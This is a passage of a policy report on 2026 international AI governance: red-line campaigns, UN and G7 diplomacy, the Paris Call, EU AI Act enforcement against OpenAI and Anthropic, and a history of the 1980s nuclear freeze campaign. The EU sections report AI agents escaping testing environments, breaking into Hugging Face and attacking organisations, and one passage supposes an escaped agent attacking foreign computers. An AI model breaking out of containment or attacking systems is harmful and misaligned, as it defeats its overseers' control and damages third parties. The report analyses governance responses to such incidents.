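| States endorse a first set of red lines at the February 2026 AI summit in India | The campaign held a workshop there, but its list of existing red lines includes none from the summit |
| The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief on clear and verifiable red lines | The co-chairs declined to recommend any policies in the panel's first report |
| The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva produces a summary of red lines in July | The dialogue took place; some experts who discussed it afterwards found it abstract, and the next session is in May 2027 |
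| Willing states put red lines on the agendas of the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a group of emerging economies | G7 leaders discussed AI in June and adopted a declaration on protecting children online |
| A UN resolution or a ministerial statement opens the way to treaty negotiations | No sign of either |

With less than four weeks to go, governments had no agreed list of prohibitions, no way to verify compliance and no body to oversee it. They came closest on child safety, where the G7 leaders promised coordinated measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. The scientific panel's co-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Global Call, feared that recommending policies would politicise the panel's evidence.

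China has been building its own institution. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a place for countries to work together on innovation, a very different role from that of an inspectorate.

The campaigners held six workshops in five countries in six months and found that participants kept naming the same six dangers. But their website overstates what politicians have said. It lists Vice President JD Vance among leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, which is very hard to reconcile with the administration's record.

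### The Finnish–Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, a year after the campaign began, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal from a group of governments, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed by then. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and the call remained open to more signatories. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign, and neither France nor Britain was on the list at the launch.

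The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

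None of this prohibits anything. A model that crossed a threshold would lead to a meeting, and the leaders did not say what the meeting could decide. The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies, and no signatory promised to pass a law, so Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, overstates their position by describing them as urging binding safety measures.

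American advocates had already used state frontier laws to secure much of what the leaders asked of companies, including published safety frameworks and, in Illinois, outside audits. The international institution was new, but the signatories only proposed exploring it.

### The Security Council briefing

Two days later, France used its month as president of the UN Security Council to hold a briefing on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. That week, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

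The speakers included the heads of two companies that would have to obey any rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also asked for common ways to measure capabilities and classify incidents. Bengio wanted a shared reporting system and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

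Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the proposal closest to a red line. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop these weapons by any method, so the ban would add little to governments' existing obligations to one another. It would add more if it required each government to make developers prevent their models from helping private individuals build such weapons.

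The meeting was a briefing, so the Council took no decision. A binding decision looks out of reach, because any of the five permanent members can veto it and at least two object to international control. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports that Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed any new global structure. China seems more willing. Its ambassador called for cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security, and *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

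Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that Britain would put AI at the centre of the G20's discussions when it takes over the group's presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global safety standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The G20 works by consensus, so the American government could hold up an agreement there too.

The executives' requests deserve some caution. A company risks little by asking the Security Council for safeguards that the United States can block. OpenAI had made a more serious commitment two weeks earlier, when it asked Congress for mandatory national rules. But its president, Greg Brockman, had been among the biggest donors to a super PAC network that favors light regulation. A chief executive's requests in New York don't reliably predict what the company's money will support in an election.

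### The American position

President Trump gave the American answer in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, the day before the briefing. He said that the United States "totally rejects" international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme". The country would encourage AI, "not rein it in", but would watch it closely and try to keep its lead safely and responsibly, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

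Trump also attacked the advocates, Roytburg reports, linking those who think AI will "kill us all" with the people who raised the alarm over global warming. He refused to "stifle growth" of something he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution.

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more measured at the Security Council. He accepted that countries should talk about AI, but warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure. He told allies that the United States wanted them to share in AI's benefits.

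A year of campaigning had not changed this position. Kratsios had told the Council much the same in September 2025, the month the Global Call began, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. He repeated it in February 2026 at the summit in India, where the campaign had hoped for a first set of red lines. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" and warning against "bureaucracies and centralised control".

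The administration objects that limits would slow American companies down and that an international body would have authority over American decisions. The first objection applies equally to a statute passed by Congress. As for the second, a red line need not create such a body, because governments could agree on a limit and each enforce it under its own law. The second objection applies more strongly to the Finnish–Norwegian proposal for a new UN institution than to a simple ban, such as one on AI control of nuclear weapons.

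The White House does make international agreements about AI when they promote the industry. Tanner and colleagues describe Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. At its June 2026 summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the European Union joined the partnership at that summit and supported the Finnish–Norwegian call three months later. They evidently saw no conflict between the two. Their joining also means they were not using cooperation on chips as leverage to get American safety rules, which is the kind of pressure a boomerang would need.

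Washington has also resisted limits set by companies. The Global Call's website lists Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon as a sign of progress. But in June Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A developer that adopted some of the campaign's red lines on its own could lose federal business.

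### The incident channel with China

The United States made only one new international commitment on AI safety that autumn, and it was to China. Before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. On 26 September, however, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November.

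The channel commits the two governments to talk. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), they would use it to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, but the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. Neither government agreed to stop doing anything or gained a right to inspect the other's laboratories, so the channel provides little assurance that either country would match the other's restraint. It could still be valuable in an emergency. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese computers, for example, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack.

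Campaigners had little visible part in the channel, which came out of a summit that also dealt with tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, American coal exports, rare earths and fentanyl ingredients. It closely resembles another item from the same meeting, a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the idea. This all suggests that the channel came from ordinary bargaining between the two powers.

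The Finnish–Norwegian call also asked for shared incident reports, but it probably did not prompt the American–Chinese mechanism. Officials from both countries had already discussed the mechanism when the call came out, two days before Xi arrived, and Trump and Xi had talked about the need for AI guardrails at an earlier meeting in 2026. The Global Call's examples are all prohibitions and do not include an incident line.

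Advocates may have helped indirectly. Kelly and colleagues work at the Institute for Security and Technology, one of several American research groups that have long proposed ways for governments to communicate in a crisis. Officials could have drawn on such work. The summer's accidents probably mattered more, since they gave both governments a concrete reason to want a warning. There is no public evidence that either side agreed to the channel because activists or smaller governments had pressed for it.

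The two governments made a narrow AI agreement in 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the 2026 channel, that agreement states a limit, although neither country can check whether the other respects it.

### The Paris Call

France tried a different approach by asking companies to sign a declaration alongside governments. President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, many by video, on 9 November. The declaration, published as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), cites the Security Council meeting and the Finnish–Norwegian call as groundwork.

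France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies that also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Google, Meta and China did not sign. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign either.

The signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards. Macron summarised the other priorities as better alerts after serious incidents and more responsibility for developers. The companies also promised outside testing and mechanisms for shutting models down. These commitments are more specific than anything in the Finnish–Norwegian call, and some of the signatories build frontier models.

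CeSIA, which had helped to launch the Global Call, fairly criticized the declaration as weak. The signatories set no shared limit on risk, so a company could test a model, find a serious danger and still release it without breaking a common rule. They also have not yet created their evaluation framework. Like the White House's "morally binding" accord of September, the declaration sets no penalty for companies that ignore their promises.

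Still, a shutdown promise is related to one of the Global Call's ten examples, the ban on systems that nobody can turn off. If OpenAI or Anthropic wrote the promise into its published safety framework, California could enforce it even if the federal government did not sign the declaration. But Google and Meta, two of the developers that most need to be covered, would have made no such promise.

### Traces in American politics

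If the international campaign were helping American advocates, they would probably use it in their domestic campaigns, at least as an argument. A natural place to check is the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), an appeal that a broad group of mostly American organisations published in March, six months after the Global Call.

The declaration opposes systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown, which closely matches two of the Global Call's examples. It also demands a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public supports doing so. None of the Global Call's ten examples would ban superintelligence as such.

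The signatories have much less in common. The declaration's website lists 42 endorsing organisations, and only one of them, PauseAI, is also among the organisations behind the Global Call. However, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed the Global Call in their own names, and their organisations endorsed the declaration.

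| | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Main request | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | Limits on AI that keep humans in charge |
| Typical supporters | Scientists, former heads of government, AI safety groups, Chinese research institutes | Trade unions, religious and family groups, consumer and child-safety campaigners |
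| Supporters active in American campaigns | Encode, Center for AI Safety, Scott Wiener | Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, Alliance for Secure AI, Tech Oversight Project |

The declaration's supporters are better placed than the Global Call's to influence American politicians, though the Global Call's list is more useful for getting a meeting with a foreign ministry. Unions and churches have members in most congressional districts. The declaration's supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, as well as the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Three of the four nonprofits that sued AI developers in San Francisco in November had also endorsed the declaration.

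No bill before Congress, congressional hearing or campaign advert is known to mention the Global Call. This finding is weak because it rests on news coverage and published summaries, and a full-text search of bills, hearing transcripts and candidates' websites might find a mention. But if the Global Call had become a significant argument in Washington, some of the coverage would probably have mentioned it.

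Two senators have raised similar ideas. In a November letter, Senator John Hickenlooper suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, which is close to the Global Call's example on self-improvement. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence. Both could have arrived at these ideas without an international campaign, since AI researchers had discussed the dangers for years and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had already drawn Congress's attention to them.

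Wiener and Encode are the most direct link, which runs from American lawmaking to the international campaign. Legislators had finished work on SB 53 before the Global Call began, so the call's signatories could not have shaped the bill. The campaign gives its appeal more authority by presenting Wiener on its website as the author of California's AI safety legislation.

Opponents have found the international effort useful. With the phrase "globalist scheme", Trump turns a dispute about safety into one about sovereignty, on which Republican politicians may find it harder to disagree with him. More Republican voters favoured shared standards than opposed them in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, so the risk should not be exaggerated. But the poll came three months before the speech, and a Republican senator who wants to limit dangerous AI now has good reason to describe the limit as an American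 law.

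## European Union law applied to American AI companies

The European Union can regulate American AI companies without the US government's consent. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based, so American developers that want European customers have to comply. This is the closest present case of foreign leverage over American AI, but it is not quite a boomerang. The pressure falls on companies instead of their government, and European legislators wrote the rules to protect Europeans, not to help American campaigners who had failed at home.

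Some American campaigners have taken an interest in the EU AI Act. The Future of Life Institute has a policy team in Europe and publishes a newsletter about the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter asking EU leaders to enforce the frontier rules fully, up to removing models from the market. The letter's supporters include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the two nonprofits that run the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

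### Duties for the most powerful models

The first draft of the Act covered only applications of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, legislators added rules for the underlying models, as Bertuzzi (2026) explains in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it built the model, disclose its use of copyrighted material and tell other businesses what the model can do.

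Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. *Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, gives the developer four duties:

- test the model by current methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
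- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use
- report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattack

Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and Gulf News' *AI law kicks in* reports that the company called the rules "legally questionable". Meta must still comply with the Act, but while signatories can point to the code, it has to show the Commission in some other way that its safeguards are adequate.

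Developers that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. They also promise to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. No American state law has a general rule like this. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the rule is weaker than a red line, but the AI Office sees the developer's reasoning and can challenge it.

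### The Commission's powers and the maximum fine

Developers have had to follow these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and obtain access to a model to test it. Previously, it had to persuade developers to grant access. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it.

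Lawyers and journalists disagree about whether the Commission can take a model off the market. The Next Web reports that it can restrict market access. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office has no such power and can impose only fines. The disagreement comes from the wording of *Article 93*, which in the European Commission's text says the Commission may "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined.

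*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a company for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

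For a company with $40 billion in turnover, a fine of 3 per cent would be $1.2 billion. That is 400 times the $3 million that California, New York and Illinois together could impose for a first violation in each state. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3 per cent of turnover is more.

The size of the European market gives the Commission more leverage than the fine does. Suppose the same company makes a quarter of its sales, or $10 billion a year, in the EU. Leaving Europe to escape the rules would lose it sales worth over eight times the maximum fine every year. But it could instead withhold one risky model from European customers while still selling its other models there, and nothing in the Act would stop it from selling the risky one to Americans.

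### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission almost immediately had reason to use its powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were in talks with both companies by 31 July.

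In late August the Commission sent more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia requests for information on safety, security and how they trained their models. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

The AI Office gave OpenAI and Anthropic closer attention. Both had voluntarily given it documents, but the office found them insufficient and demanded more, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the first requests to leading developers dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

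The Commission asked further questions in November. According to Uuk's newsletter, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. California's attorney general had needed a subpoena to get a count of incidents from OpenAI alone. The Commission can request one from every large developer that sells in Europe without suing any of them.

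The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could start in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not accused either company of breaking the law and has not yet fined any developer under these rules.

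### The research exemption

Both companies could argue that the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) does not cover the incidents because they happened during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Scannell told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives a full summary of the dispute.

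The Commission accepts part of this argument. An official told Euronews that it would not police the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in Europe, so the Act would apply in its case. The Commission also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped to negotiate the Act, replied that companies need more certainty. He thinks legislators should change the law if the exemption covers escaped models.

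Each side can find some support in the wording. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the attack on another company's servers happened in the real world. But the phrase normally describes a trial a developer has planned, and OpenAI had not planned for its agents to escape.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, interprets the exemption as ending when a company starts using a model for its own work, even if no customer ever sees it. On this reading, the Act would cover a model that engineers use to write the company's software, provided there was a sufficient link to Europe, but not a model still undergoing its first tests. A separate exemption protects models that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, such as a small model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it.

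That reading helps the Commission with models a company already uses internally, but less with the incidents it is investigating. The outcome there could depend on whether each model was already on the market. The Next Web reports that the models that attacked Hugging Face included OpenAI's flagship, Sol, while MLex describes them as unreleased. If OpenAI was already selling one of them in Europe, it would struggle to rely on an exemption for models not yet on the market.

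The Commission has another argument, which does not depend on treating an escape as a product launch. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to do so. This argument seems more promising, but the Commission would still have to show that the Act covered the model. Both companies sell other models in Europe, so they have good reason to answer the Commission's questions whatever the courts decide about testing.

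### What American states took from Europe

European rules can spread when companies follow them elsewhere or when other legislatures copy them. Companies seem more willing than legislatures to adopt them. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports research finding that nearly half the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures have no legal duty to follow it. Citing a law takes little effort, though, and does not prove that a company has changed its practices. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few national legislatures following the European model beyond those of Peru, which has passed two such AI laws, and Canada and Brazil, which had drafted similar ones.

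Colorado's 2024 act, since replaced, is the clearest American case of copying European law. European influence on the frontier laws is harder to establish. California's SB 53 drew on the AI Act and has much in common with the code of practice, which came out in July 2025, less than three months before Governor Newsom signed the bill. SB 53 and the code both require a safety framework, a report on each new model and prompt notice of serious incidents. The code lists four risks for developers to examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first three also appear in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk.

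Similarities between the European code and California's legislation can also come from a shared source. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish their own. The experts in Brussels and the legislators in Sacramento were both turning this practice into rules. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols, nine months before the first draft of the code appeared. These dates make it possible to sort the main provisions by origin.

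| Provision in the state laws | European version | Earlier source | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The AI Office receives it; the developer publishes a summary only where necessary | Companies' own policies, from 2023; SB 1047 | Parallel invention from a shared source |
| Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | American origin |
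| California's 15 days to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Act's 15-day limit for high-risk systems | Possibly copied |
| New York's 72 hours to report an incident | Same as above | SB 1047 | American origin |
| California's duty to assess risks from internal use | The Act does not mention internal use expressly | None in the Act | American addition |

The code probably influenced New York's law less than California's. New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before the final code was published, and any later European influence would have come mostly through the text New York borrowed from California. Neither state's law mentions the code, but that is weak evidence against influence, because an American sponsor has few reasons to advertise a European source.

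The European code mainly has developers inform a regulator, while California and New York make them publish their frameworks. The code asks for more on incidents than the state laws do, giving a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if no one is hurt. The state laws might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act.

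In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers that had signed the European code as complying with California's requirements. SB 53 did not adopt this proposal.

### American retaliation and European delay

The Trump administration treats European technology rules as attacks on American business. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law separate from the AI Act, Trump threatened the bloc with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that enforcing the AI Act could provoke the same reaction.

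The Commission sent its information requests the following month despite the threat. Requesting documents is a small step, however, and fining OpenAI a billion dollars would take much more resolve, because European carmakers and other exporters could face tariffs in response.

The EU has already softened other parts of the Act. The Commission refused when industry groups lobbied for a delay in mid-2025, as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* describes, but it proposed one that November. The package deferred the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI and gave developers of general-purpose models more time to update their documentation, according to Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025). Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules, which cover fields such as education and migration, will now apply from December 2027 and August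 2028. The Commission's powers over frontier models still took effect on time, so the changes have mostly not affected the rules that AI safety advocates care about.

Staffing may be a tighter limit. Forty of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The office oversees some of the world's richest companies and competes with them for recruits. The open letter to EU leaders warns that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asks for the means to check them.

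European enforcement also exposes American advocates to the charge of helping foreigners govern the United States. When the Commission fined Musk's social network X in December 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people by foreign governments. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, from the country, accusing him of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. Those disputes concerned social media, but a politician could easily say the same about an order to withdraw an American AI model.

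The EU may invite that charge by seeking allies in Congress. Uuk's newsletter cites a Financial Times report that the EU hopes the Democrats' victory in the midterms will make a global AI agreement easier. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss such an agreement. Democrats may welcome the discussion, but a safety bill needs Republican votes in the Senate, and a European endorsement is unlikely to win them.

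Advocates can use the European rules without lobbying the European Union. When a developer tells Congress that safety frameworks or incident reports would be too expensive, advocates can point out that the company already prepares them for the EU's AI Office. Congress could then require the company to give the same documents to an American agency.

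## The nuclear freeze campaign, 1980 to 1984

The nuclear freeze campaign sought an international limit almost entirely through American politics. It wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop, at the same time, adding to their nuclear arsenals. It used town meetings, ballot measures, Congress and a presidential election to try to get Washington to propose this. The campaign won most of its local votes and one House vote, but the two governments never agreed to a freeze. Historians still dispute whether it changed American policy in other ways.

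### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher in Massachusetts, proposed a nuclear freeze to a meeting of peace groups in December 1979. Many of them already wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, even if the Soviet Union did not. Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, quotes Forsberg's advice to ask for a halt by both countries, because then "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

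In April 1980 Forsberg's institute and three religious peace groups published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, as well as missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Each side would keep what it had, and reductions could follow. Forsberg argued that neither side would lose by stopping, because the two arsenals were roughly equal and each could already destroy the other country many times over.

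The proposal also addressed a newer danger. Both countries were building missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's missiles before launch, which gave each a reason to fire early in a crisis. In *Physics Today*, Feiveson and a colleague describe the popular demand for a freeze as a reaction to this competition.

### Why the freeze had to be mutual

American voters wanted to stop the arms race but did not trust the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* reports a New York Times/CBS poll in which 72 per cent supported a freeze by both countries, but only 30 per cent would support one that gave the Soviets an advantage. Kemper's *More Than a FREEZE* cites research showing that support depended on both countries stopping, Americans believing they could verify the freeze, and the arsenals being equal at the start. In polls from the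 period, 82 per cent opposed the United States disarming alone.

The campaign did not create the majority in favour of a freeze. In June 1981, when few Americans had heard of the campaign, Gallup found 72 per cent in favour of an agreement to build no more nuclear weapons. Five polls in 1983 averaged 72 per cent support for the freeze and 20 per cent opposition. The questions differed, so the matching figures don't prove that opinion did not change. But they suggest that the campaign mainly gave people a way to act on a view they already held, and made politicians take that view seriously.

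Forsberg and other organisers took care to look respectable. They put the national headquarters in St. Louis instead of on the East Coast. They planned to win over peace groups first, then churches, unions and professional bodies, then the wider public, and to enter elections only after that. Supporters in western Massachusetts ignored the timetable and put a freeze proposal on the ballot in November 1980.

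### From town meetings to the Senate

The table shows the campaign's main votes. The local results come from Wittner, and the state totals and presidential result come from Santese (2023), in *The SDI*. The congressional figures come from Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590*, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* and *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*.

| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
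| November 1980 | Towns in western Massachusetts | 59 of 62 backed the freeze |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 159 of 180 backed it |
| 5 August 1982 | House: replace the freeze resolution with a Republican alternative | Adopted, 204–202 |
| September and November 1982 | State ballot measures | 9 of 10 states approved the freeze |
| Autumn 1982 | City and county ballot measures | 34 of 37 passed |
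| 4 May 1983 | House: amended freeze resolution | Passed, 278–149 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate: set aside Senator Edward Kennedy's freeze amendment | Set aside, 58–40 |
| 6 November 1984 | President: Ronald Reagan against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze | Reagan won 59% of the vote and 49 states |

Local success brought the freeze to Congress. On 10 March 1982, Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, introduced a freeze resolution in the Senate. Representative Edward Markey had already introduced one in the House. The Kennedy–Hatfield text asked the two countries to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze, which disappointed Forsberg, who wanted an immediate one. But the resolution brought the campaign national press coverage that two years of local organising had not.

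On 12 June nearly a million people marched in New York, in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. The campaign delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million American signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations. The march did little to move the Senate. Its Foreign Relations Committee had rejected the freeze that week and backed Reagan's plan to negotiate reductions instead, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982).

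The House came much closer in August, but it adopted an alternative that called for a freeze only after both countries had sharply cut their forces to equal levels (Congressional Research Service, 1982). If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have been a tie and the alternative would have failed.

The autumn ballot measures were advisory. California's only required the governor to write to the president and other officials. Still, the measures covered about a third of the American electorate, and by the campaign's count 11.6 million people voted for a freeze and 7.9 million against. New Jersey approved its measure with 66 per cent of the vote (Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*), while California, Reagan's home state, approved its own with only 52 per cent. Arizona was the only state to reject the freeze, with 41 per cent in favour (The Christian Science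 Monitor's *Citizens get their say in referendums across the nation*).

Democrats gained 26 House seats in the same elections, which made the 1983 resolution much easier to pass. Mackay reports in *The nuclear freeze resolution* that it still took 42 hours of debate over six days. Opponents used the time to add amendments. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reports that one would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a set period. The resolution was not binding, and Reagan would probably have vetoed it if the Senate had passed it.

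Later that month the House released $625 million for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. Only 149 members had voted against the freeze, so dozens of the members who voted for the MX money must also have voted for the freeze. Supporting the freeze evidently let them satisfy voters without giving up a weapon.

In the Senate, 34 members supported the freeze in March 1983 (*Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*). Kennedy's side had 40 votes in October, still well short of a majority.

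### Reagan's response

The White House treated the campaign as a serious threat to its weapons programme. In spring 1982 it set up a group of officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies to argue around the country against the freeze. Robert McFarlane, who chaired the group and later became national security adviser, told its members and their deputies to make at least four appearances each within thirty days. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* bases this account on an interview with McFarlane.

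The administration mainly argued that a freeze would preserve a Soviet advantage. After the House vote, Reagan said that he too wanted a balance of forces, but that an immediate freeze would prevent one (Reagan Library (1983)). He also attacked the campaigners, saying in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the movement. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence of Soviet control, and a declassified FBI report later supported the chairman.

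These accusations may have hurt the campaign's image. A poll for TIME found that the share of Americans who considered it a genuine grass-roots drive fell from 38 to 32 per cent in the second half of 1982. Support for the freeze itself barely changed.

On 23 March 1983, a week after the House began debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for missile defences in space. He said it could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which sounded much like what the campaigners wanted. Santese shows that officials had been planning since 1982 to present Reagan as someone who shared the public's fear of nuclear war. The speech suited that plan, though it surprised some of Reagan's advisers.

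Reagan's re-election in 1984 ended the freeze campaign's best chance of success. His strategist Richard Wirthlin recalled that fear of nuclear war had been "a huge vulnerability" and that Mondale seemed within reach that summer. But the Democrats did not offer voters a clear choice, because their platform backed the freeze while leading Democrats also supported new missiles. By the end of the year, the freeze campaign had spent its money and exhausted its volunteers. It merged with an older disarmament group in 1987.

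### The European peace movements

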